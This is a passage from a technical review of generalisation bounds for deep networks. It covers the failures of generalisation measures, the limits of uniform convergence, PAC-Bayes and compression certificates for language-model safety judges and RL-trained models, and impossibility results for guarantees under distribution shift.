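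Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because it can hide complete failures. A measure that predicts the effect of a change correctly in 19 experimental settings and is always wrong in the twentieth still has an average accuracy of 95%. They trained networks on the same two datasets with different widths, depths, learning rates and training set sizes, and evaluated 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. For each measure, they looked for the setting in which it most often mispredicted whether the gap would grow or shrink. Every measure was wrong 100% of the time in at least one setting.

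Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, and norm measures were the best at predicting the effect of the learning rate. No measure reliably predicted the effect of changing width or depth, although some based on PAC-Bayes bounds were right in a large share of those settings.

A scientific explanation need not be rejected because it fails in one setting out of many, and Dziugaite and colleagues treat the worst case as a starting point for finding out what went wrong. A guarantee, however, has to hold in the worst case, because its user cannot know in advance whether a new network is one of the exceptions. Even a perfect ranking would show only which of two networks has the smaller generalisation gap. To get an error rate from the ranking, we would have to compare the new network with networks whose test error is known and assume that it resembles them.

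### Small changes in training, large changes in the measure

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined how much the measures change when performance hardly changes. Their main example is the path norm, a leading norm measure. It is calculated by squaring every weight in the network, feeding in an input of all ones, adding up the outputs, dividing by n and taking the square root. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on between 100 and 50,000 pictures of clothing.

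With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, another optimiser, at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and went up and down. When Adam's learning rate was cut to a tenth, the path norm again started at 100,000 or more, then fell by four orders of magnitude. Changing the optimiser and learning rate barely affected the test error. Another experiment gave wrong labels to a growing share of the training images. With SGD, even whether the path norm rose or fell as that share grew depended on the learning rate. It fell at 0.001 and rose at 0.1.

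Zhang and Louis compared measures using pairs of networks with the same architecture and training dataset, and with test errors within one percentage point. They varied the optimiser, learning rate, stopping rule and random seed. The table converts their scores into the typical ratio between a measure's values for the two networks in a pair, as a median over six combinations of dataset and architecture.

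| Measure | Typical ratio at nearly equal test error |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1.0 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| Sharpness (as 1/σ) | 1.5 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialisation | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 10²⁸ |

The last figure is so large partly because the measure multiplies the spectral norms of the layers. If the norm of each of 50 layers doubles, the product grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

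These measures fall short partly because different weights can compute the same function. In some networks with normalisation layers, multiplying all the trainable weights by a constant does not change the output. For these networks, Zhang and Louis proved that a suitable schedule with an exponentially growing learning rate gives the same function at every step as ordinary training, but with ever larger weights. When they tried this on handwritten digits, the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error stayed almost the same.

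Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should respond to the optimiser, since the optimiser influences which function the network learns. They criticise only large swings in a measure when predictions and test error barely change. They also acknowledge that stability is not enough. The number of parameters is perfectly stable, but it cannot distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although the test errors were very different.

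### A classifier that generalises and a bound that cannot show it

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that these failures may come partly from uniform convergence itself, and not only from the lack of the right measure. They first trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, one example at a time. As the number of training examples, n, grew, the test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), while two well-known bounds based on norms and margins grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the error falls to about 30% of its former value and the bounds become more than six times as large. The bounds behaved better when the networks trained on larger batches. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* finds no strong evidence that the networks' margins were distorted only around the training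 examples, which would have been a fairly harmless explanation.

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a case in which one can calculate everything. Each input has two parts. The first is a short vector that points one way for the label +1 and the opposite way for −1. The second is random noise in D dimensions, where D is much larger than n. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one training step, which adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

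For an input with label +1, the first part contributes 4 to the classifier's output. If the input is new, the noise contributes a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 32√(n/D), which is about 1 when D is 1,000 times n. The output is then negative, and so wrong, for only about 4 new inputs in 100,000. If the input is a training example, the noise contributes about 32, because the weights contain a copy of that noise. The output is then about 36, and the training error is zero.

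If we reverse the noise in every training example and change nothing else, the output becomes about 4 − 32 = −28 for an example with label +1 and about 28 for one with label −1. The classifier therefore gets every example in this altered dataset S′ wrong. Yet because the noise is symmetric, S′ is as likely to be drawn from P as the original S.

A uniform convergence bound may fail on a fraction δ of datasets, but on the rest it must hold for every classifier in the class. If δ is at most 1/4, the bound holds on both S and S′ for at least half of all datasets S. It must therefore hold on S′ for the classifier trained on S. That classifier has 100% error on S′ and almost zero risk, so ε must be almost 1. Restricting the class to classifiers that this training procedure produces does not help, even if we keep only those with a tiny risk.

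The effect also occurs in a trained neural network. Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units on up to about 65,000 points. Its test error fell as the training set grew. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again gives a dataset as likely as the original, and the network misclassified all of these points.

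On S′ the measured error is far higher than the risk, but users concerned about safety worry about the opposite case. The argument therefore does not rule out a one-sided bound, which only limits how far the risk can exceed the measured error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but they note that existing techniques are two-sided and show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which look one-sided, have the same problem.

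Another way to rescue uniform convergence is to apply it to a simpler surrogate. In the linear example, let g be the classifier h with its noise weights set to zero. It has few parameters, so uniform convergence gives a good bound on its risk, and

R_P(h) ≤ R_P(g) + Pr(h(x) ≠ g(x)).

Nagarajan and Kolter reply that a good bound for g does not fully explain why h generalises. That is a fair objection if the aim is explanation, but a certificate needs only the inequality. One can even estimate the last term from new, unlabelled inputs, as long as they come from P. For a deep network, the hard part is finding a g that is simple enough to have a good bound and still agrees with h almost everywhere. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks do have this structure, with a simple overall boundary and many tiny fluctuations around the training data.

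### Why no formula works for every algorithm and distribution

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove a limit that does not depend on uniform convergence. It applies to any estimator that takes a trained network and its training set and estimates the risk. If the class of functions has a large VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, every such estimator is off by at least about 1/8 for some training algorithm and distribution. This holds even if some function in the class makes no errors. Large networks usually meet the condition, since their VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of weights.

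The proof compares two situations that the estimator cannot distinguish. It starts with 1,000 images for which the class contains every possible labelling, and P gives each image equal probability. The true labelling is chosen at random, and 500 training examples are drawn from P. At least 500 images remain unseen, and the training labels give no information about the labels of those images.

In the first situation, the training algorithm happens to favour the true labelling and outputs it, so its risk is 0. In the second, the algorithm picks at random among all labellings that agree with the training set. It gets about half of the unseen images wrong, so its risk is about 25% or more. In both situations the output is a random labelling that agrees with the training set, so the network and training set have the same joint distribution. The estimator therefore cannot distinguish a risk of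 0 from a risk of 25%, and any single answer is wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of the two situations.

An algorithm that favours the true labelling by luck is rather artificial, so it seems reasonable to give the estimator the algorithm that produced the network. Gastpar and colleagues show that this leads to a trade-off. When there is too little data to learn every distribution under consideration, an algorithm that does well on some distributions must do badly on others. If both kinds of distribution often produce the same training sets, even full knowledge of the algorithm does not reveal which kind the data came from.

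The numerical example uses linear functions in arithmetic modulo 11, where any two functions disagree on 10/11 of all inputs. The learned function is therefore either perfect or wrong about 91% of the time. For algorithms biased towards a suitable subset of these functions, every estimator of this error rate has some distribution on which it is off by at least 0.45 with a probability above 40%. Choosing between the two possible error rates by coin flip would be wrong half the time. The example is far from image classification, but neural networks can represent similar functions, and some specially designed ones can learn them.

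The theorems do not rule out bounds tied to a particular algorithm and a particular set of distributions. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for large networks state such assumptions explicitly. They acknowledge that others may disagree about which published bounds the theorems cover, or about whether a bound needs to be tight in every case. A bound used as a certificate only has to be valid, and small for the network in question, so it does not need to be tight in every case.

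In the example with 1,000 images, however, a bound that is valid for every algorithm must be at least about 25% for nearly all labellings, even when the network is perfect. It can be much smaller only for a small minority of functions chosen before anyone sees the data. A held-out test avoids this problem by using labels that the estimator does not have. Without such labels, some assumption must connect the unseen images to the seen ones, even though training and deployment use the same distribution here.

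## What has been proved about the error of trained networks on data like their training data?

In the example with 1,000 images, a bound computed from training data alone could be small only for a minority of functions chosen before seeing the data. Compression bounds and PAC-Bayes bounds rely on such a choice, favouring functions that have short descriptions or differ little from a starting point fixed in advance. Since 2017 they have produced non-vacuous guarantees for real networks, but only for data drawn from P.

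### Paying for a function in bits

Hoeffding's inequality covers one function fixed before the data. To cover many functions at once, give each function h a weight π(h) before seeing the data, so that the weights add up to at most 1. This set of weights is the prior. Then apply the inequality to each function with a permitted failure probability of π(h)·δ instead of δ. The chance of a failure anywhere is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function h satisfies

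R_P(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √((ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The inequality holds for all the functions simultaneously, so training may now choose h after looking at the data. This guarantee requires the term ln(1/π(h)), which is large for functions with little weight.

Description length gives a convenient prior. Suppose a code assigns each function a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. If L(h) is the length of the string for h, the numbers 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), so they can serve as weights. The penalty for h, which is the negative natural logarithm of its weight, is then L(h)·ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit. The nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

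The prior only has to be independent of the examples used to compute the bound; it does not have to be a good guess. If no function with a short description fits the data, the bound will be large but still valid.

This approach can distinguish the two networks that the VC dimension could not, one trained on true labels and one on random labels. Suppose a network has memorised n random yes/no labels. Fewer than 2^(n−10) functions have descriptions shorter than n − 10 bits, so they can produce fewer than one in 1,000 of the 2^n possible labellings. The network's description therefore almost certainly takes about n bits or more, and the added term is at least about √(0.69/2), or 0.59. This puts the bound above 50%, which is correct because new random labels can't be predicted better than chance. If the labels instead follow a pattern that a network described in n/100 bits can reproduce, the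 added term is only about 0.06.

### Distributions over networks

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this idea to randomised networks, which draw their weights from a distribution ρ. The prior π is also a distribution over weights, and the price is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

KL(ρ‖π) = the average of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) when h comes from ρ.

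Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the usual form of the theorem, which McAllester introduced and Maurer tightened. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution ρ satisfies

average R_P ≤ average R_S + √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)),

where both averages are over networks drawn from ρ. If ρ puts all its weight on one function h, the KL divergence is ln(1/π(h)), and the result is almost the same as the bound above.

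Randomness lowers the KL divergence because a weight that tolerates noise doesn't need a precise description. Suppose π is a normal distribution centred on the initial weights and ρ is one centred on the trained weights, both with standard deviation s for every weight. The KL divergence is then the squared distance from initialisation divided by 2s². If the distance is 10 and s is 0.1, the divergence is 5,000 nats. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, this adds about 20 percentage points to the training error. If the network tolerates noise with s = 0.2, it adds only about 10. The bound therefore depends on both distance from initialisation and sharpness, two of the generalisation measures discussed earlier.

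### From handwritten digits to language models

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, showed that PAC-Bayes could give a useful bound on the error of a network with far more parameters than training examples. They trained a network on a two-class version of the handwritten-digit task, then adjusted the noise around its weights to make the bound as small as possible. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Escaping Parameter Space* that the resulting bound was about 17%, while the test error was about 2.5%. The best later bound they list for a randomised network on handwritten digits, from 2021, is about 2.3%. Photographs were harder, and a 2022 compression bound for CIFAR-10 was about 58%.

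Lotfi and colleagues (2024) extended compression bounds to language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. The usual loss for predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), cross-entropy, has no upper limit. They therefore mixed the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the V tokens in the vocabulary, giving the uniform distribution a small weight α. This limits the loss to at most log₂(V/α), or about 19 bits if V is 50,000 and α is 0.1.

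They also had to shorten the description of the weights. They started from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's weights fixed and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices. They then restricted these additions to a small random subspace. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) objects that such compression makes the language model substantially worse. In all this work, the certified network is randomised or compressed, and usually not the one people would want to use.

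### An 80-bit adaptor, worked through

Starting from a model that is already good at the task makes the bound's complexity term smaller. If the model was fixed before anyone drew the sample, it belongs to the prior and adds nothing to that term. Only the adaptor, the set of changes made to the model, adds to it.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply this to safety judges, language models that classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Their most compact adaptor, LoRA-GT, can have as few as one trainable number per layer, which controls the size of a fixed random change to that layer's weights. For Llama-Guard-3-8B, a judge with 32 layers, they round each number to 2 bits, which makes 64 bits. All the layers share one 16-bit scale, which brings the total to 80 bits, compared with 576 if each layer had its own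 scale.

A decoder also needs the description's length to find where it ends, and stating that length takes another 11 bits in the code that Lamb and colleagues use. The total is therefore 91 bits, or about 63 nats. Suppose the judge gets 10% of 10,000 training examples wrong, and we want 95% confidence. The simple formula adds √((63 + 3)/20,000), or 5.7 percentage points, which gives an error bound of 15.7%.

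Lamb and colleagues use a tighter bound, which takes into account that errors vary less when they are rare. It compares the training error q with a possible risk p by

kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

and the bound is the largest p for which

kl(q‖p) ≤ (L(h)·ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / n.

The second logarithm is about 8 nats, so the right-hand side is 71/10,000, or 0.0071. With q = 0.10, the largest such p is about 14%. The published certificates also count the bits for a random seed, a flag bit and up to five bits that record which configuration was chosen. If these added 16 bits in total, the bound would rise to 14.3%.

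By contrast, an ordinary LoRA adaptor took between 0.8 and 28 million bits to describe in the experiments. One million bits is about 693,000 nats, or 69 for each of the 10,000 examples, which makes the bound almost exactly 100%. Lowering the bound to 14% at that description length would take nearly 100 million examples. With 10,000 examples and the same training error of 10%, the bound reaches 50% at a description length of about 5,300 bits.

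A held-out test can bound the judge's error rate without a description of the judge. If the judge makes 1,000 errors on 10,000 new examples, the exact binomial upper limit on its error rate is about 10.5%. About 220 held-out examples with the same observed error rate are enough for a limit of 14%.

### What the safety-judge certificates cover

Lamb and colleagues used four public benchmarks to train adaptors of several sizes for five judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used the same examples for training and for the certificate. The table gives the range over the five judges.

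| Benchmark | Training examples | Test error, ordinary LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certified limit, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On BeaverTails, the best certificate is less than one percentage point above the measured test error, which is very tight for a bound computed from training data. But the most accurate adaptors were the ordinary LoRA ones, and every one of them had a bound of 100%. The comparison slightly favours the ordinary adaptors, because the table shows the setting with the lowest test error. Even so, on Egida two of the five judges made about twice as many errors with the certifiable adaptor as with the ordinary one.

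Each certificate covers one judge, one distribution of prompts and one source of answers. The answers in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B, so the limit of 16.9% applies only to the judge's error on Alpaca-7B's answers. Egida mixes the answers of ten models, and Lamb and colleagues point out that a certificate for the mixture does not transfer to any one of them, because it limits only the average error over all ten. An operator who changes the model, its system prompt or its sampling settings needs a new certificate.

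The prior also has to be independent of the certification examples, so the frozen judge must not have been trained on them. A held-out test depends on the same assumption. Lamb and colleagues know of no such overlap, but it is hard to rule out for models trained on large amounts of public text.

### Reinforcement learning with a checker

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes an answer, a program checks it, and training makes answers that pass more likely. The program might compare a number with the known solution or run unit tests on code. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) derives compression bounds for this kind of training.

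One difficulty is that the same model can answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time, because it samples its tokens at random. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers as a separate input whose distribution does not depend on the model. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the adaptor, so the usual argument applies. With m training prompts, k answers to each prompt and an adaptor of C bits, the true accuracy is below the measured accuracy by at most

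(1 + 1/√k) · √((C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)),

with probability at least 1 − δ.

They tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries. In each domain, they trained a large LoRA adaptor as a teacher. They then trained a student with only 3,984 adjustable numbers to imitate the teacher, and rounded each number to one of five values. The students took 3,426 to 7,987 bits to encode and kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy. The certificate applies to the rounded student, not to the teacher.

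For mathematics, the student took 7,726 bits and there were 456,285 training problems, so the penalty was about 8.6 percentage points. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a random 4,096 of the training problems, with 64 answers to each, which added another 2.2 points. For database queries, with about 2.5 million training problems, the two penalties totalled only 6.0 points. Across the four domains, the certified accuracy was 6–11 points below the student's measured accuracy but 9–51 points above the base model's, so the gains from training cannot be mere memorisation of the training problems.

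A held-out test would still have given a tighter bound. If 4,096 of the mathematics problems (less than 1%) had been kept out of training, the same kind of calculation would have given a penalty of about 2.4 points instead of 10.9.

### Certifying the network people use

One can certify an unmodified network by comparing it with a surrogate that has a good bound of its own. As with Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, the network's risk is at most the surrogate's risk plus the rate at which the two disagree, and unlabelled inputs from P are enough to estimate that rate. Bazinet and colleagues did this for a ResNet-18 classifier with a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10. They set aside some of the training images to measure disagreement and tried several kinds of surrogate. At 99% confidence, a randomised surrogate with a PAC-Bayes bound gave an upper bound of 28.1% on the original network's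 risk, and a compressed surrogate gave 35.1%. An older type of bound, based on the norms of the weights, was vacuous by about 19 orders of magnitude.

The tightest limit, 17.4%, came from a surrogate trained on a random subset of the training images and tested on the rest, so the surrogate's own bound comes from a held-out test. The bounds for the other two surrogates also mostly measure how an already trained network performs on images that were not used to train it. The randomised surrogate started from a network trained on 60–70% of the training images, and its KL divergence from that network was only about 1.6 nats. The compressed surrogate started from a network trained on half the images, and Bazinet and colleagues report that further training improved it only marginally, if at all.

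Göring and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of a separately trained surrogate. It gives each new input the most common label among the labelled examples whose representations in the network's last hidden layer are closest to its own. They divide the training set into five parts and train a network on four of them. On the fifth part, they measure how often the classifier is wrong and how often it disagrees with this network. They then measure, on separate unlabelled inputs, how often this network disagrees with the final network trained on all the data. The final network can be wrong on an input only if the classifier is wrong or at least one of the two disagreements occurs, so its risk is at most the sum of the three probabilities.

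For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the three measured rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. With allowances for chance, the bound was 12.4%, a reported 8.0 points above the test error. For the same architecture on CIFAR-100, the bound was 44.6% and the test error was 19.4%. For a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the test error was 37.1% but the bound was 99.3%, largely because networks trained on slightly different data often disagreed.

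Unlike a compression bound, this bound applies to the network that people would deploy. But it requires labelled examples that were not used to train the first network. Göring and colleagues used the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images as the unlabelled inputs, but those images have labels, and testing the ResNet-50 directly on them gives an upper bound of about 4.7% on its risk. Even without those labels, one could test the first network directly on the fifth part of the training set and skip the nearest-neighbour classifier. If the first network had an error of 5%, the bound on the final network would be about 7%.

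Göring and colleagues also certify classifiers for ImageNet. They use the unchanged representation from DINOv2, a network that other researchers had trained. They divide the labelled validation images into about 40,000 reference examples for the nearest-neighbour classifier and 10,000 for evaluation. The measured error is 20.9%, and the certified limit is 23.1%. The limit holds only for the nearest-neighbour classifier, not for others built on DINOv2. This too is a held-out test, because nothing was trained or adjusted on the evaluation images except the number of neighbours, which was chosen from seven options. The calculation allows for that choice.

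### Bounds reported for shifted data

Two of these papers also report certificates for data from a different distribution. Göring and colleagues applied their method to ImageNet-V2, a newer test set collected by following ImageNet's original procedure, on which classifiers do worse. With DINOv2, the nearest-neighbour classifier had an error of 37.5% and a certified limit of 43.0%. But both the reference examples and the evaluation examples were labelled images from ImageNet-V2, so the new distribution took the place of P, and the bound does not connect performance on ImageNet with performance on ImageNet-V2.

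Sample size explains the wider margin, 5.5 points instead of 2.2, better than the harder setting to which Göring and colleagues attribute it. ImageNet-V2 left only about 2,000 images for evaluation, and with 10,000 images the same error would have given a margin of about 2.6 points.

The theorem that Zhu and colleagues prove for out-of-distribution data likewise requires a labelled sample from Q that played no part in choosing the adaptor. With m′ prompts from Q and k′ answers to each, the penalty is

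(1 + 1/√k′) · √(ln(2/δ) / (2m′)).

This bound no longer depends on the description length or the training set. It is Hoeffding's inequality applied to a test on Q. Zhu and colleagues used it to test each student on the three domains in which it had not trained. The mathematics student's certified accuracy on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy, while the database student's certified accuracy on mathematics was 4 points below the base model's accuracy. Such tests are useful, and they are easy to run where a program can check the answers. But they can certify performance on Q only with samples from Q, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees fail under a shift without labelled data from the new domain.

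A short description does not guarantee a small error after a shift either. The straight line fitted to y = x² in the earlier example takes only a few dozen bits to describe. With enough data, a compression bound would nearly match the line's small error under P, yet the line is far off at x = 3.

### What does a training-set bound add to a held-out test?

The practical argument for training-set bounds is that they leave all the labelled data for training. Lamb and colleagues stress this advantage for safety data, which are often scarce. They compared their certificates with held-out tests that used 0.1% to 50% of the training examples. Their certificates were tighter by up to 27 percentage points when the held-out share was very small. The held-out tests became tighter once they used about 10% of the examples on the two smallest benchmarks and about 1% on Aegis.

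Ten per cent of Egida is only 79 examples, and the certificate loses its advantage when the test set is larger. On the separate Egida test set of 196 examples, one of the judges made 31 errors, which gives an exact binomial upper limit of about 21% on its error rate. The certificate from 792 training examples gives a limit of 36%. Holding data out also did little harm to training. In Lamb and colleagues' comparison on the smaller Llama Guard model, adaptors chosen by their certificates had an average test error of 21.7%, while adaptors trained on 90% of the data and chosen by a test on the remaining 10% had an average of 20.9%.

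Training-set bounds have a clear advantage when people reuse data. A compression bound holds for every function in the code at once, so a team can try any number of adaptors on the same examples, compare their scores, and still have a valid bound for the one it chooses, as long as the bound counts that adaptor's complete description. Recording a choice among 1,000 configurations takes ten bits, which would raise the bound in the 80-bit example by about 0.2 points. The simple guarantee from a held-out set no longer holds once its scores influence the design.

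The other argument, made by Wilson in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), is that these bounds help to explain generalisation. He argues that large networks seem puzzling if we measure complexity by the number of parameters or by everything a network could represent. But a model that can represent almost anything can still favour simple functions, a preference he calls a soft inductive bias. For example, a high-degree polynomial has this preference if training penalises the higher powers more heavily. It fits simple data with a simple curve and uses the higher powers only when the data require them. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds express such a preference through the prior, without limiting the size of the function class.

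This answers the puzzle of random labels rather well, because a network able to memorise noise can still generalise if it has found a short description of real data. The argument less clearly explains why the networks people actually use generalise. In the safety-judge experiments, the adaptors with the lowest test errors had vacuous bounds, so these bounds cannot be the reason they generalise. Wilson's side could reply that the size of a compressed file is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description, which may be much shorter. However, no algorithm can compute that length in general. The bounds also do not explain why training found a compressible function.

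Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal bound the error of two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, by counting the internal features the models use. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, identifies these features. The bound becomes non-vacuous at about 50,000 evaluation samples. They concede that a plain Hoeffding bound for the frozen model would be tighter, but argue that it would give no insight into the model's structure.

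Göring and colleagues more directly tested their explanation that the arrangement of classes in the last layer causes generalisation. They trained networks on photographs of house numbers with a penalty that pushes apart the representations of images from the same class. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while test accuracy fell towards chance as the nearest-neighbour classifier got worse. A held-out test would have revealed the drop in accuracy but not where in the network it came from. The penalty may have changed other things about the networks, so the result is good but not conclusive evidence for the explanation.

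## Can anything be guaranteed when the data change and nothing is assumed about the change?

The bounds in the previous section cover only data from P. Even with a better formula, a closer look at the weights and a lot of unlabelled deployment data, we may be unable to extend them to a different distribution Q, as a small example shows.

### Two worlds with the same evidence

Suppose a network sorts objects that are round or square and red or blue. In the training data, half the objects are round and red, with the label "accept", and half are square and blue, with the label "reject". The correct rule is to accept round objects in the shape world and red objects in the colour world. In the deployment distribution Q, each of the four combinations of shape and colour makes up a quarter of the inputs. The two rules give opposite labels to the mixed objects (round and blue, or square and red),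 which make up half of Q.

A network that classifies by shape makes no errors under P in either world. Its risk under Q is 0% in the shape world and 50% in the colour world.

Any procedure that computes a certificate for this network may use labelled examples from P, unlabelled inputs from Q and the network's weights. It may also retrain the network or prove theorems about it. This information has the same probability distribution in both worlds, so the procedure's output does too. If the certificate is valid at least 95% of the time in the colour world, the limit it gives there must be 50% or more at least 95% of the time. The same is then true in the shape world, where the network is perfect.

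More data from P would not help, because P never produces a mixed object. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, by contrast, a larger training set would eventually have included every image.

A different network can do slightly better. Any answer to a mixed object is right in one world and wrong in the other, so a network's risks in the two worlds add up to at least 50%. A network that rejects all mixed objects has a risk of 25% in each world, which allows a certificate of 25%, the lowest possible for any network.

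In general, some labelling rules survive all the evidence and assumptions, and any of them could be the correct one. A valid certificate for a network f must therefore be at least

the largest value of Pr_Q(f(x) ≠ g(x)) over all surviving rules g.

If the network follows a surviving rule, the certificate is the largest share of deployment inputs on which another surviving rule differs from the network. Assumptions lower the certificate by eliminating rules.

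The example assumes covariate shift and that the correct answer depends on shape alone or colour alone. Without the second assumption, some surviving rule contradicts the network on every mixed object, so the certificate for any network is at least 50%. Zhao proves more generally that if P never produces inputs from some region and nothing constrains their labels, no method that learns only from P can guarantee a low error there. The certificate must then be at least the share of Q in that region. Without covariate shift, every label could change at deployment, and the only valid certificate is 100%.

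### A bound with a term nobody can see

The best-known bound for shifted data comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For two-class problems and every function h in a class H,

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½·d(P, Q) + λ.

The divergence d measures how differently the functions in H can disagree with each other on the two distributions:

d(P, Q) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of |Pr_P(h ≠ h′) − Pr_Q(h ≠ h′)|.

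The last term, λ, is the smallest value of R_P(h) + R_Q(h) over all functions h in H. It is small if one function in H does well on both distributions.

To prove the bound, let h* be the function that achieves λ. Treating h* as a surrogate for h, as in the previous section, gives R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h*) + Pr_Q(h ≠ h*). By the definition of d, the disagreement under Q is at most the disagreement under P plus ½·d(P, Q). h and h* can disagree under P only where at least one of them is wrong, so Pr_P(h ≠ h*) ≤ R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Adding the three inequalities gives the bound.

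In the example, let H contain only the shape rule and the colour rule. They never disagree under P and disagree on half of Q, so d is 1 and half of d is 50%. The table gives the bound for the network that follows shape, and includes two further worlds that produce the same training data.

| Correct rule | R_P | ½·d | λ | Bound on R_Q | True R_Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept round objects | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
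| Accept red objects | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Accept everything except square blue objects | 0 | 50% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Accept round objects in training and square ones at deployment | 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The bound is correct in every row, and in the first two it equals the 50% from the two-worlds argument. But the evidence is the same in all four worlds, so we cannot use it to determine λ. Labelled data from P and unlabelled data from Q are enough to estimate the first two terms, but estimating λ also requires labelled data from Q, because λ contains R_Q(h*), an error rate under Q. Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough labelled deployment data to estimate λ would not need to adapt a classifier from P.

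They illustrated their theory on Amazon reviews, training classifiers on one type of product and testing them on another. They left λ out because they judged it negligible, reasoning that a single good classifier probably exists for all products, since reviewers praise and complain in much the same words whatever the product. This is plausible, but it relies on knowledge of English rather than on the unlabelled reviews.

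Even the divergence is hard to bound in practice. To approximate it, Ben-David and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of review apart. If that classifier fails, the distributions may be similar, or the classifier may just be poor, so the method gives a lower limit where a certificate needs an upper one. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution and a class of VC dimension v, the full theorem also adds an allowance for chance of

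4·√((2v·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m).

Their linear classifiers had a VC dimension of 1,601, and they had at most 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each product type, which makes the allowance about 9, or 900 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take about 420 million reviews of each type. They showed that the bound rises and falls much as the real error does, which makes it useful for deciding how to combine data from two sources. They did not offer it as a numerical guarantee for these data.

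A popular way to reduce the divergence is to train a network's internal representation so that inputs from P and Q look alike. Zhao warns that this can raise λ. If we delete colour from the inputs in the example, both distributions contain equal numbers of round and square objects, so the divergence falls to 0. The measurable part of the bound drops from 50% to 0, although we have learned nothing about the correct labels. In the colour world, λ rises from 0 to 50%.

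### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that no learning method can do without any of these terms. They consider learners that receive labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and three possible assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence and a small λ. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough for learning to succeed, but covariate shift combined with only one of them is not. In that case, for every learner and all sample sizes, some labelling rule gives the learner an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

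The proofs construct pairs of worlds like those above. An example with 2,000 points in order along a line shows why a small divergence is not enough. Training inputs come from the odd-numbered points and deployment inputs from the even-numbered ones. H contains rules that answer 1 below some threshold and 0 above it, so two rules disagree only between their thresholds. The numbers of odd and even points in any such interval differ by at most one, so half the divergence is at most 0.1%. The training points all have the label 0 in both worlds, while the deployment points all have the label 0 in one world and 1 in the other. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no point occurs in both distributions. Whatever the learner outputs, its error rates on the deployment points in the two worlds add up to 100%, so it gets at least half of them wrong in one world.

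A small λ is not enough. If every deployment object in the shape and colour example is mixed, λ is 0 in both worlds, but the two errors again add up to 100%.

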